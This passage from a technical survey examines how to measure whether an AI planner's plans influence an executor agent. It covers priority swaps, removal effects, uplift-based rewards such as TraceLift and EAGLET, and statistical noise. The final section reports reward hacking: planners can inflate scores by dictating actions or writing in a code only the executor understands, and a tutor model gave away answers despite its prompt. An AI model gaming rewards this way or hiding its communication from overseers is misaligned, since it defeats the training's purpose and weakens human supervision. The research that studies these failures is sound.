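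Measuring listening on data pooled from all the games can miss it entirely. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always picks the best response. The best response to the same message differs from game to game, so across many games the messages and responses can look unrelated. A plan such as "open the record with the disputed charge" would have the same problem if it led the executor to open record A on half the tickets and record B on the other half. Lowe and colleagues therefore calculate the mutual information within each game and then average over the games. The equivalent for plans is the mutual information between plan and actions given the task.

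Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define influence for a single message. They compare the receiver's behaviour after the message $m$ with its average behaviour over all the messages $\tilde m$ that the sender might have sent in the same situation $s$:

$$c=D\Big(p(a\mid m,s)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde m}p(\tilde m\mid s)\,p(a\mid \tilde m,s)\Big)$$

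Averaged over the sender's messages, $c$ is the mutual information between message and action.

Jaques and colleagues used this quantity as a training reward in two games where agents harvest apples from a shared supply. Agents with the reward learned faster and collected more apples for most of the training. In one game, agents did best when the part of the network that wrote messages was trained only on the influence reward.

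They argue that influential messages have to be useful, because nothing forces the receiver to act on them. The receiver learns only from its own reward in the game, so it should come to respond only to messages that help it. This argument doesn't apply to an executor that has learned to follow plans, because it will act on a useless plan too. A planner can therefore influence the executor without helping it.

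### Paired plans that differ in one priority

*The Default Trap*, by Li and colleagues, applies this kind of intervention to plans for recent language models. It uses 160 tasks: 96 in retail support, 28 in airline support, and 36 from AgentDojo, a benchmark of travel, messaging, office and banking tasks. In each task, the agent can look up two useful pieces of information, A and B, in either order without changing any records.

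For each task, the researchers prepared pairs of plans that differ only in the words that set the priority. In one travel task, the first plan begins "The investigation of ratings for the listed Paris hotels comes first." The second has "prices" instead of "ratings". The rest of each plan is to choose a hotel, report its name, rating and price range, and add a calendar reminder.

The executor ran twice with the A plan, twice with the B plan and once with no plan. Two wordings of each pair and two executors, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 Mini, brought the total to 3,200 runs. Each run covers only a "decision window", which closes when the executor looks up A or B or when something else ends the run. There are eight possible outcomes:

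- it reads A;
- it reads B;
- it reads both with a single call;
- it reads something else;
- it makes an error that ends the run;
- it replies without calling a tool;
- it attempts a change to a record or another action that the researchers hadn't approved;
- it uses up its ten responses.

The percentages include all eight outcomes. Leaving out the last six would have hidden whether a plan made the executor more likely to reach either target.

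Two differences in probability summarise the results. Priority control is the change in the probability of reading A when the plan's priority switches from B to A. The removal effect is the probability of reading A with the A plan minus its probability with no plan:

$$D_A=p_A(\text{A plan})-p_A(\text{B plan})\qquad R_A=p_A(\text{A plan})-p_A(\text{no plan})$$

On the retail tasks, Luna read A first in 90.89% of runs with the A plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B plan. Swapping the A plan for the B plan lowered the rate by 90.63 percentage points (priority control), while deleting the A plan lowered it by 5.99 points (the removal effect). A researcher who had only deleted the plan might have concluded that Luna hardly responds to plans. Li and colleagues call the risk of this mistake the default trap.

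An accounting identity connects the two numbers. Adding and subtracting the no-plan probability splits priority control into two parts:

$$D_A=\underbrace{p_A(\text{A plan})-p_A(\text{no plan})}_{R_A}+\underbrace{p_A(\text{no plan})-p_A(\text{B plan})}_{G_A}$$

For Luna on the retail tasks, this is 90.63 = 5.99 + 84.64, after rounding.

$G_A$ depends only on the default and the B plan, so 84.64 of the 90.63 points would have been the same whatever the A plan contained. In the support example, replacing the generic plan with "B first" lowers the probability of opening A from 0.85 to 0.01, a change of 84 points, even though the generic plan contributed nothing. A swap measures how the executor responds to plans it could receive, so a large effect doesn't show that the plan actually written added anything.

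The identity has a second form. Since the eight probabilities add up to one, any fall in A under the B plan must appear as a rise in B or in the other six outcomes. With $p_O$ for the combined probability of those six, $G_A$ equals $R_B+p_O(\text{B plan})-p_O(\text{no plan})$, and so

$$D_A=R_A+R_B+p_O(\text{B plan})-p_O(\text{no plan})$$

In Luna's retail runs, the B plan raised the probability of reading B from 2.60% to 94.01%, so $R_B$ is 91.41 points. The combined probability of the other outcomes fell by 6.77 points, from 12.50% to 5.73%. The sum is 5.99 + 91.41 − 6.77 = 90.63 points.

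The last two terms help explain what a plan did. For Mini on airline tasks, the B plan raised the probability of reading B by 91.96 percentage points. Of these, 68.75 came from runs that would otherwise have read A, and 23.21 came from a fall in other outcomes. The plan redirected the executor from A to B and also made it more likely to read either A or B.

All six combinations of task type and executor show the same pattern:

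| Tasks and executor | Reads A with no plan (%) | Priority control, A (points) | Removal effect, A plan (points) | Removal effect, B plan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Luna | 84.90 | 90.63 | 5.99 | 91.41 |
| Retail, Mini | 75.52 | 76.82 | 5.73 | 76.30 |
| Airline, Luna | 89.29 | 99.11 | 9.82 | 100.00 |
| Airline, Mini | 71.43 | 92.86 | 24.11 | 91.96 |
| AgentDojo, Luna | 66.67 | 67.36 | 18.75 | 48.61 |
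| AgentDojo, Mini | 66.67 | 68.75 | 20.83 | 57.64 |

Some of the small removal effects are close to the largest possible. Luna already read A in 89.29% of airline runs without a plan, so the A plan could add at most 10.71 points, and it added 9.82.

The plan failed on some tasks, which the averages don't show. In the hotel task, Luna asked for prices in all five runs with the first wording, including the two whose plan put ratings first. Even with identical inputs, two runs had different outcomes up to 18% of the time, depending on the executor, the tasks and the plan, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence of control.

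### Which empty plans each test detects

The support example shows how removing or swapping each of the three kinds of empty plan would change the probability of opening A. Each entry is the probability with the original plan minus the probability after the intervention, in percentage points.

| Intervention | "A first" (restating) | Generic plan | Arbitrary plans, always obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
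| Remove the plan | 6 | 0 | 0 on average, but +15 or −85 for any one plan |
| Replace it with "B first" | 90 | 84 | 85 on average |

Removing the plan exposes restating and generic plans. It exposes arbitrary plans only if the researcher draws many plans for the same ticket and averages the results, because any single arbitrary plan appears to have a real effect.

The swap exposes none of the three by itself, but it separates two explanations for a small removal effect. If the swap also changes little, the executor is probably ignoring the plan. If the swap changes a lot, the executor does respond to plans, but this one added little to what it would have done anyway. The difference matters to a supervisor who intends to edit plans before approving them, because editing a plan achieves nothing if the executor ignores it.

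Shuffling plans between tickets, a counterpart to the scrambled messages, tests whether the plans depend on the ticket. If the planner ignores the ticket, giving each ticket a plan written for another leaves the mix of actions on every ticket unchanged, so the test exposes both arbitrary and generic plans. It misses plans that merely restate the executor's default when that default differs between tickets, because a plan that restates the default for one ticket may redirect the executor on another.

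### Reversing the list of records

A removal effect depends on the default, and the default can depend on details unrelated to the plan. To test this, Li and colleagues took 20 retail and 20 airline tasks in which the agent retrieves a list of the customer's orders or reservations. A was the first record in the original list and B was the last. They then reversed the list without changing the plans or the records' contents. They ran 2,160 decision windows with three executors, adding Gemini 3.8 Flash to Luna and Mini.

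Without a plan, the executors mostly read whichever record came first. Reversing the list lowered the probability of reading A by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the executor and the type of task. For Luna on retail tasks, the probability fell from 96.7% to zero. Priority control was the same in both orders, at 100 points for five of the six combinations of executor and task type and 96.7 points for the sixth.

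When the list was reversed, the A plan's removal effect for Luna on retail tasks rose from 3.3 points to 100, while the B plan's fell from 100 to zero. The same plan restated the default under one order and overturned it under the other. The A plan's estimated likelihood gain would also rise, from 0.03 nats to infinity, because Luna never read A from the reversed list when it had no plan. Whether a plan restates the default therefore can't be judged from its text alone, because it depends on everything else in the executor's input.

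### How much of the plan matters

A plan may contain one sentence that directs the executor and several that do nothing. In a further 3,240 decision windows, Li and colleagues compared full plans with the priority sentence alone. On retail and airline tasks, the single sentence gave 86.7 to 100 points of control over reading A. Using the full plan instead changed this by −6.7 to +10.0 points, and every 95% interval for the change included zero. The intervals for reading B also included zero, except for Mini on retail tasks, where control was 90 points with the sentence alone and 80 with the full plan (95% interval for the difference −20.0 to −1.7).

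High priority control is therefore not evidence that the rest of a plan has any effect. The rest may still matter later in the task, after the decision window has closed at the first relevant look-up.

In 1,080 further runs, covering 40 tasks, the three executors carried on to the end so that success rates could be measured. On retail and airline tasks, priority control over the first look-up was between 82.2 and 100 points, but success rates differed from the no-plan rate by only −6.7 to +5.1 points, and all 12 intervals included or touched zero. Across all the tasks, the differences ranged from −19.4 to +8.3 points. In Gemini's airline runs, control was 100 points, but the success rate was 30.8% with no plan, 30.8% with the A plan and 33.3% with the B plan. The plans also raised the number of tokens the executor used by about half.

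Priorities could still affect success. The researchers chose tasks in which the agent could read A and B in either order, so the order was unlikely to matter much. With only 12 to 15 tasks of each type, sizeable effects could also have gone unnoticed. The largest drop, from 100% to 80.6%, came from Gemini on the AgentDojo tasks, where control was weakest at 33.3 points. The cause may have been some other part of the plan, which stayed in the executor's input throughout.

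### Editing a coding agent's plan

Some plans consist of general phases and contain no single priority to switch. For these, a researcher can delete, add or move a phase. *From Plan to Action*, by Liu and colleagues, does this with its standard four-phase plan for coding agents (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate). Besides the standard plan and no plan at all, the study tests six edited versions:

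- no reproduction phase;
- no validation phase;
- extra phases at the start and end for running the project's existing tests;
- an extra phase at the end for summarising the changes;
- patching before reproduction;
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps as a reminder.

Moving a phase gives the clearest evidence of how much the plan influences the model. Under the standard plan, Devstral-small scored 0.99 out of 1 for following the prescribed order on the bugs it solved. When the plan put patching before reproduction, the model still reproduced bugs first, and its score fell to 0.75. The model mostly follows the standard order even with no plan, and that order scores exactly 0.75 under the new plan because three of the four phases are still in the right relative order.

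An executor can also appear to follow an edited plan that didn't influence it. When patching was moved earlier in the plan, DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, which matched the edited plan. But it also tended to do this when it had no plan.

Deleting a phase is harder to interpret. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced bugs in many runs, so that phase partly restated what they do by default. But they reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan. Omitting a step may act as advice to skip it, so the shortened plan isn't a neutral baseline for measuring what the step added.

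Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan hurts performance more than having no plan. Part of the evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote malformed tool calls on 349 of the 500 bugs without the reproduction phase, and on 413 with the summary phase added. A summary at the end should hardly affect how a model calls its tools, so the edits seem to have disrupted the model in a way unrelated to the advice they removed or added. Lowe and colleagues similarly warn that removing messages may make a neural network fail simply because its input looks unfamiliar, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Swapping one complete plan for another of the same form reduces this risk.

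A plan sometimes did harm. Without a plan, each model solved between 11 and 34 bugs that it hadn't solved with the standard plan. That count fell to between 4 and 16 when the researchers repeated the runs to rule out chance. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test for the bug, and the agent then kept revising its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. These plans did influence the agent's actions, but they made the outcome worse.

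Chance plays a large part in such comparisons. The researchers ran the standard plan three times, and depending on the model, only 287 to 401 of the 500 bugs gave the same result every time. With patching moved forward, DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 bugs instead of 191, but its success rate on the bugs with stable results fell slightly, from 38.3% to 38.0%.

### Whether the plan lasts through a long run

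A plan might direct the executor's first action but have no influence by the thirtieth. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested for this using the model's internal activations. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a plan early in each of 80 ALFWorld household tasks, then continued the task. Before each later action, Mehta and Datta gave the model two versions of the history of actions and observations, identical except that one omitted the plan and the request for it. They then compared the activations from the two versions using cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of activations point in the same direction.

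The distance was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. A smaller Llama model showed a similar drop, from 0.382 to 0.068. But in an exploratory test on 15 tasks with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before acting, the distance instead grew over the run to about 0.13.

The drop could occur even if the plan still mattered. After the first action, both histories contain the thought and action that the model wrote while it could see the plan, so the rest of the history may already carry some of the plan's influence. Any edit that removes the reasoning has to apply to both histories. When Mehta and Datta removed it from only one, the two versions already differed before the plan had been written.

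This test can't detect empty plans, because a generic plan also adds text and shifts the position of everything after it, which could change the activations without changing any action. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that isolating the effect of the plan's content would require a comparison with filler of the same length or with a shuffled plan, which the study doesn't include. Swapping the plan's priority halfway through a run and counting the changed actions would test more directly whether the executor still responds to the plan.

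A separate experiment measured what happens when an agent loses its history, as often happens in long runs that exceed the model's input limit. Each condition had 150 runs:

| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| System prompt and the last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan didn't help, and the difference between 22.0% and 20.7% is only two runs. The agent apparently needed its record of what it had seen and done. Reminders seem to have worked better in the coding study, where Liu and colleagues report that all four models solved more bugs with them. But those agents still had their history, so they only needed their attention drawn back to the plan.

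### Planting a reason or a conclusion

Researchers can also insert text into a model's own reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, each containing an expert's action and a worse alternative. The model had to pick the better action after its own reasoning, with no reasoning, or after a plausible but wrong argument for the alternative, inserted as if the model had written it. The researchers tested the original Qwen3-8B and a version trained to make such choices.

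| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct after the wrong argument | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Chose the action that the wrong argument favoured | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The original model shows the same pattern as Luna on the retail tasks. Removing its reasoning changed accuracy by about one point, but planting a different argument changed it by more than 40. The model was therefore very responsive to reasoning, even though its own added little to its accuracy. Removing that reasoning may still have changed some individual choices, since gains and losses can cancel out in overall accuracy.

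Training made the model's own reasoning more useful, as removing it now lowered the model's score by almost six points. Training also made the model much less likely to follow a wrong argument. A strong response to planted text is therefore not always desirable. An executor that rejects bad plans will score lower on a test that uses them, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it isn't paying attention to the plans.

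*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used smaller insertions. Its agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately, to see which move it preferred at that point. In half of the decisions, the preference had settled by 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the reasoning also explicitly committed to a move. The preference had settled before that statement in all but about one case in a thousand, typically more than 500 tokens earlier. The statement predicted the move very well, but the model already preferred that move before writing it.

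A different statement at the same stage could still change the move. At 240 points in the reasoning, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, and again made the model choose immediately. They report the results for the 201 cases where the second choice wasn't the move the model had eventually made. The model chose the asserted move every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it chose the asserted move 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the interruption itself explains little of the effect.

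The model also followed reasoning from a different situation. When the researchers combined the grid from one decision with partial reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on the grid. Because the model had to answer immediately, these tests don't show how often it would have detected the mismatch if it had continued reasoning.

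A sentence supporting the model's current first choice had much the same effect as a restating plan. It raised the average probability of that choice from 0.757 to 0.989, a gain of roughly 0.27 nats, and did not change the preferred move.

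## Whether the plan raises the executor's success

A plan can change what the executor does without making it any better at the task. Success uplift tests for improvement directly. It is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it:

$$U=P(\text{success}\mid\text{task, plan})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{task})$$

Suppose the support agent succeeds if it first opens the record that contains the answer. When the answer is in A, the uplift is +6 percentage points for "A first" and −84 for "B first". When the answer is in B, it is −5 for "A first" and +88 for "B first". Unlike likelihood gain and mutual information, uplift requires a way to check whether the executor succeeded.

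A plan can have a high likelihood gain but little uplift, or the reverse. If both records contain the answer, the plan "B first" still gains 2.18 nats and redirects the executor in most runs, but success rises only from 95% to 99%. Li and colleagues recommend evaluating a plan's control over actions together with task outcomes.

A plan can also greatly raise the executor's success rate while barely changing the probability of any action. Suppose a task takes 30 actions, and each carries a 2% chance of a fatal mistake, such as overwriting the only copy of a file. Without a plan, the executor finishes 55% of the time. A plan with the instruction "back up every file before changing it" cuts the risk to 0.1% per action, and the executor finishes 97% of the time. The expected likelihood gain is only 0.016 nats per action and 0.48 nats for the whole run, less than a quarter of the gain from "B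 first".

A success rate also counts every failure equally. If a mistake costs $5,000, a plan that lowers its probability from 2% to 0.1% saves $95 per task on average, although its uplift is only 1.9 percentage points. It makes sense to weight failures by cost when some are much worse than others.

### TraceLift

In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) use uplift to train a planner. In their method, TraceLift, the planner writes a reasoning trace for a mathematics or programming problem. The trace sets out the approach and any special cases, and an executor uses it as its plan. Training never changes the executor, so any improvement has to come from the traces.

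Each trace gets its reward in five steps:

1. The executor answers the problem with the trace in its input. A checker tests the answer and returns $V$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
2. The executor attempts the problem $K$ times with the trace and $K$ times with the trace left out, under the same sampling settings. The main experiments use $K=3$.
3. Subtracting the second success rate from the first gives the estimated uplift, $\hat u$. The method clips it to the range from −1 to 1, which changes nothing, because the difference between two success rates always lies in that range.
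4. A separate model reads the problem and the trace, without the executor's answers, and gives the trace a quality score $m$ between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the uplift by this score.
5. The reward is half the checker's result plus half the product:

$$R=0.5\,V+0.5\,m\,\hat u$$

Suppose the executor solves a problem in one of three attempts without the trace and in all three with it. If the quality score is 0.9 and the answer in step 1 passes, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.80. If the trace leaves success at one in three, the reward is 0.5 when the answer passes and 0 when it fails. If the trace lowers success to zero, the reward is −0.15. A higher quality score therefore raises the reward only when the trace helps the executor, and it increases the penalty when the trace misleads the executor.

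Han and colleagues trained the quality model on 6,000 groups of traces, each with one good trace and several copies containing planted errors. For code, the scoring rules also penalise traces that give away the finished program. On held-out mathematics problems, the quality model ranked the good trace above a flawed copy in 99% of comparisons. A general-purpose model using the same scoring rules gave full marks to 95.5% of traces, so its scores hardly distinguished between them.

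As with the log-probability reward for reasoning, subtracting a baseline affects training less than one might expect, because the no-trace success rate, $q_0$, is the same for every trace on a problem. If the executor's success rate with a trace is $q$, the expected reward is

$$0.5\,q+0.5\,m\,(q-q_0)$$

The baseline $q_0$ determines whether a high quality score raises or lowers the reward. If every trace had the same quality score, subtracting $q_0$ would not change the order of the rewards.

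### What the uplift term added

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on four code benchmarks, with three partial versions of the reward for comparison:

| Reward used to train the planner | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 50.49% |
| Checker's result only ("execution-only") | 52.28% |
| Full TraceLift reward | 54.89% |
| Uplift removed, quality score added directly | 51.55% |
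| Checker's result removed | 52.69% |

The percentages fit a total of 1,228 test items, so the full method's lead over execution-only training is 32 items. That lead could be partly luck, but the full method also came first on each of the four benchmarks and beat execution-only training by 1.96 and 2.44 points with two other models. Compared with execution-only training, the planner solved nine fewer items without uplift and five more without the checker's result, but these differences are too small to interpret. The full method beat these two versions by 41 and 27 items, which is better evidence that both parts contribute.

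The planner solved 54.89% of items with three comparison runs ($K=3$), more than with one (53.75%) or five (53.18%). Han and colleagues suggest that one run is too noisy, while averaging five weakens the contrast between traces. The first explanation is convincing, but the second is less so, because the estimate is unbiased for every $K$ and extra comparison runs only make it more precise. The drop from three to five amounts to 21 items and may simply reflect variation between training runs.

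Longer traces don't explain the improvement. Late in training, traces averaged 136 tokens with the full reward and 166 with execution-only training, compared with 128 for the original planner. The useful additions were often small. In one problem, the program must check whether a string consists of lowercase letters, an underscore and more lowercase letters. The original planner suggested a pattern that also accepts longer strings containing such a sequence. After TraceLift training, the planner added the two characters that make the pattern apply to the whole string.

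### The error in three runs

An uplift estimate from three runs per condition is extremely noisy. If $q$ and $q_0$ are the true success rates with and without the plan, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat u)=\frac{q(1-q)+q_0(1-q_0)}{K}\le\frac{1}{2K}$$

With $K=3$, the standard error of the difference in success rates can be as high as $\sqrt{1/6}$, or 41 percentage points. Suppose an executor succeeds half the time and the plan makes no difference. The two conditions will have the same number of successes in only 31% of comparisons. In 34%, the plan will appear to raise success by at least 33 points, and in 11% by at least 67. A plan that raises success from 50% to 60% will look helpful 44% of the time and harmful 25% of the time.

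If an executor succeeds about half the time, it takes 50 runs per condition to reduce the standard error to 10 percentage points, and 200 to reduce it to 5. Training can tolerate noisier estimates because the errors tend to average out over thousands of traces, but there is no such averaging when judging one plan on one task.

Agent skills are written guides, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, tested them on 87 tasks with nine combinations of model and agent software, using three runs per condition. The skills raised overall success in all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. On 32 tasks, though, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Chance may account for much of this disagreement. If a skill made no difference and every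 combination succeeded half the time, about 95% of tasks would still show at least one apparent gain and one apparent loss.

Averages over small sets of tasks are also imprecise. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), an agent attempted 40 tasks three times each. Its success rate was 26.7% without a skill (95% interval 15.8 to 38.3) and 42.5% with one (30.8 to 54.2). Both conditions used the same tasks, so an interval for the difference would probably be narrower than these two suggest.

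*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) reports an average score improvement of 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 947 paired cases, with an interval of 0.197 to 0.230. The score rose in 689 cases, stayed the same in 171 and fell in 87. But part of the score depends on whether the agent read and followed the skill, so it measures adherence as well as success. The improvement in outcomes alone was 0.180.

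### EAGLET

Si and colleagues designed a reward for longer tasks, such as household chores and online shopping, as part of a planner-training method called EAGLET. It tests each plan on two executors of the same family. The weaker is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the stronger is the same model after further training on these tasks. Both attempt the task once with the plan and once without it. Each executor then contributes

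$$R=\begin{cases}(1+\alpha)^{\,n-m} & \text{if the task completion rate is strictly higher with the plan}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps without the plan, $m$ is the number with it, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The planner receives the sum for the two executors, plus one point for using the required format.

The bonus for short runs is large. If an executor fails after 30 steps without the plan and succeeds in 20 with it, the plan scores 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2. If it succeeds in 28 steps, the plan scores 1.44. But a plan that halves the length of an already successful run scores nothing, because the completion rate doesn't rise.

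The trained planner also helped executors that were not used in its training. Averaged over three benchmarks, scores rose from 75.5 to 82.2 for GPT-4.1 and from 84.5 to 88.1 for GPT-5. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weaker training executor, they rose from 39.5 to 59.4. The plans also shortened the runs, from 13.0 steps to 11.1 for GPT-4.1 and from 11.4 to 9.4 for GPT-5.

To test the reward, Si and colleagues trained planners on several versions of it and gave their plans to GPT-4.1 on ALFWorld's household tasks:

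| Planner | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No plan | 75.5% |
| Planner before reinforcement learning | 79.6% |
| Rewarded for the weaker executor's completion rate | 81.5% |
| Rewarded for gains by the weaker executor only | 82.7% |
| Rewarded for gains by the stronger executor only | 80.0% |
| Rewarded for gains by both | 84.0% |

The full reward's lead over the plain completion rate is 2.5 points, or about seven of the 274 test tasks, so the evidence for it is modest. The stronger executor alone gives a poor result because it already completes about 87% of ALFWorld tasks without a plan, which leaves little difference between the rewards for good and useless plans. If its chance of success were the same on every task, a useless plan would earn a reward in 0.87 × 0.13 = 11% of comparisons, when the run with the plan happened to succeed and the run without it happened to fail. A perfect plan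 would earn one in 13%. For the weaker executor, which completes about 26% of tasks without a plan, the figures are 19% and 74%.

An example from Si and colleagues shows that a single pair of runs can be misleading. Asked to put a hot cup in a cabinet without a plan, GPT-4.1 heated a mug instead, put it away and repeatedly declared the task complete until it ran out of steps. With the plan, it made the same mistake at first, but then went to the sink, found a cup there and finished in 16 steps. The plan had mentioned checking sinks, but the agent said it went there because the sink was "a neutral location", which suggests that luck played a part. The reward formula would give this plan a reward of 1.2¹⁴, or about 12.8.

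### How empty plans score

The next table applies both approaches to the support agent. The uplift columns give the true difference in success, which TraceLift estimates. The EAGLET columns show how often a plan would earn a reward from one executor, leaving out the bonus for shorter runs.

| Plan | Answer in A: uplift (points) | Answer in A: EAGLET pays (%) | Answer in B: uplift (points) | Answer in B: EAGLET pays (%) |
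|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A first" (restating) | +6 | 13.7 | −5 | 4.5 |
| Generic plan | 0 | 12.8 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Arbitrary plans, always obeyed | 0 on average | 12.8 | 0 on average | 9.0 |
| "B first" | −84 | 0.2 | +88 | 88.2 |

The restating plan has some uplift because it makes the executor stick more closely to its usual choice, which helps when that choice is right. If it left the executor's success unchanged, its uplift would be zero, like that of the generic plan. Arbitrary plans, which score well on likelihood gain and mutual information, have zero uplift on average, as they should, but individual plans vary. When the answer is in A and the executor always obeys, an arbitrary "A first" has an uplift of 15 points, while any other arbitrary plan has an uplift of −85. A planner trained on uplift would therefore learn to stop choosing at random.

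EAGLET's rule gives an empty plan a positive average reward unless the executor always succeeds or always fails, because it rewards lucky improvements without penalising unlucky declines. Training compares plans for the same task, so a better plan still tends to score higher, but the reward alone isn't evidence that a plan helped. At an earlier stage, Si and colleagues discard example plans that lower either executor's completion rate, but a plan that changes nothing can also pass this filter.

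A general reminder is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues used the same four-phase plan for every bug, so it had no mutual information with the task. All four models still solved fewer bugs without it, but the drop was small for the two whose default behaviour already resembled the plan. A plan can evidently be useful without being specific to the task. EAGLET's plans are meant to be general, since its prompt describes the desired output as "a commonly reused routine of tasks". The plan for the hot cup ends with a step to confirm that the task is complete, which would suit any household task.

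Changing the baseline can show whether a plan's specific content adds anything. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compares real plans with shuffled ones on 23 retail tasks, using four models. The real plans raised success by 7.17 points, and the shuffled plans did no worse on average than no added plan, so the advantage wasn't due to shuffled text confusing the executor. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) studies agents that write code for graphics processors. Its baseline is a fixed template with the same length and format as the plan but no information about the task. A plan borrowed from another task may well contain the same reminders as the real plan, which cancels out their effect, whereas a template with no content lacks them, so their effect counts towards the real plan's uplift.

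### Little room for improvement

An executor that already succeeds 98% of the time can improve by at most two percentage points, however good the plan is. Uplift therefore can't distinguish a sound plan from an empty one when the executor doesn't need help. A supervisor might still learn a lot from the sound plan about what the executor will do.

The gains from EAGLET's plans shrank from 19.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 3.6 for GPT-5, largely because GPT-5 had fewer points left to gain. The gains were 33% of the points Llama had been missing and 23% of those GPT-5 had been missing. TraceLift shows a similar pattern on mathematics, where it beat execution-only training by 4.51 points with Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.84 with the stronger Qwen3-4B.

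Dividing a gain by the room left for improvement can reverse a comparison. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), skills compiled from earlier successful runs raised GPT-6 Luna's pass rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, from 50.3% to 72.8% at its lowest effort setting. Claude Haiku 5.5's pass rate, at its highest effort setting, rose from 87.1% to 98.0%. Luna gained about twice as many percentage points, but the skills removed 45% of its failures and 84% of Haiku's. The adjusted figure is unstable when the executor already passes almost every run. If it fails twice in 100 runs, one lucky success would look like a 50% reduction in failures.

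Weak executors can also gain little from a plan, because they may be unable to use good advice. *SkillsBench* (2026), the benchmark behind Cheng and colleagues' tasks, includes some tasks that every tested model solves and others that none solves even with skills, so neither group can be used to tell which guidance is better. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.5 started well ahead of the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B and still gained 3.5 to 8.4 points more from the same skills, depending on the agent software.

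Advice can also make an executor fail at a task it could already do. In Cheng and colleagues' exam-scheduling task, the skills recommended integer programming, an exact but demanding method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one failed run, it got the formulation wrong and then spent its time debugging. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills. In one of them, its solver also stopped early, but the model switched to a simpler method. Uplift always depends on both the plan and the executor, so a planner tuned for one executor may hurt another.

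### The cost of running the task again

Measuring uplift takes many executor runs, while likelihood gain can often be computed from one. With $K=3$, TraceLift uses seven executor runs per trace, or four if all the traces for a problem share the three runs without a trace. EAGLET uses four runs per plan and compares eight plans per task, so each ALFWorld task takes 32 runs of up to 30 steps.

Measuring a single plan precisely takes far more computation. For a coding agent that takes 59 actions per run, the median in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's logs, a standard error of 10 points could require 100 runs and 5,900 actions. But counting successes works even with commercial services that hide their probabilities, and it doesn't require grouping differently worded actions.

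Si and colleagues report that training the planner took about 50 steps, compared with about 400 for training an executor directly, and describe this as an eightfold saving. That comparison leaves out the 400-step training that the stronger executor in their reward had already gone through.

Likelihood scoring can reduce the number of expensive runs, because Pinsker's inequality also limits how much a single plan can change the success rate, given the plan's expected gain. A plan with an expected gain of 0.02 nats over the whole run can't change the success rate by more than 10 points, so a researcher looking for larger effects can discard it without further runs. A high gain doesn't show whether the plan helped, so the plans with high gains are the ones worth running again.

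## What happens when a planner is trained on these scores

Developers can use any of these scores as a training reward. Han et al. and Si et al. both use success uplift this way. Training then strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the plans. A planner can raise its score by dictating the executor's actions word for word, settling choices that don't matter, prescribing unusual actions, or writing in a code that only the executor understands. If training also changes the executor, the score can rise because the executor gets worse at working without a plan. Each of these problems has a defence, but most of the defences have drawbacks.

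### Dictating the final actions

The most direct way to make an executor's actions predictable is to write them out in full in the plan. Suppose a tool call takes 20 tokens, and without a plan the executor gives each token a probability of 0.80 because it could word the call differently. If the plan contains the exact call and each probability rises to 0.99, the gain is 20 × ln(0.99/0.80) = 4.26 nats. That is almost twice the average gain from "B first", even though the executor might have made an equivalent call anyway. Success uplift has the same weakness, because a planner can solve the task itself and write out the solution, so that the executor only has to copy it.

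Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the plan is for. A script of exact commands lets a supervisor predict the executor's actions, but it may be as long as the log the plan was meant to summarise, and the planner has to choose every command before it knows what the environment will return.

AI tutors can learn the same shortcut. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trained a tutor model with a reward for its students' success. With no penalty for poor teaching, the tutor maximised that success by giving away the answers. Versions trained with a low penalty often took shortcuts even when their prompt forbade it, for instance by leaving the student only a fragment such as "2+3=?". Raising the penalty made the tutor give away fewer answers but also reduced the students' success.

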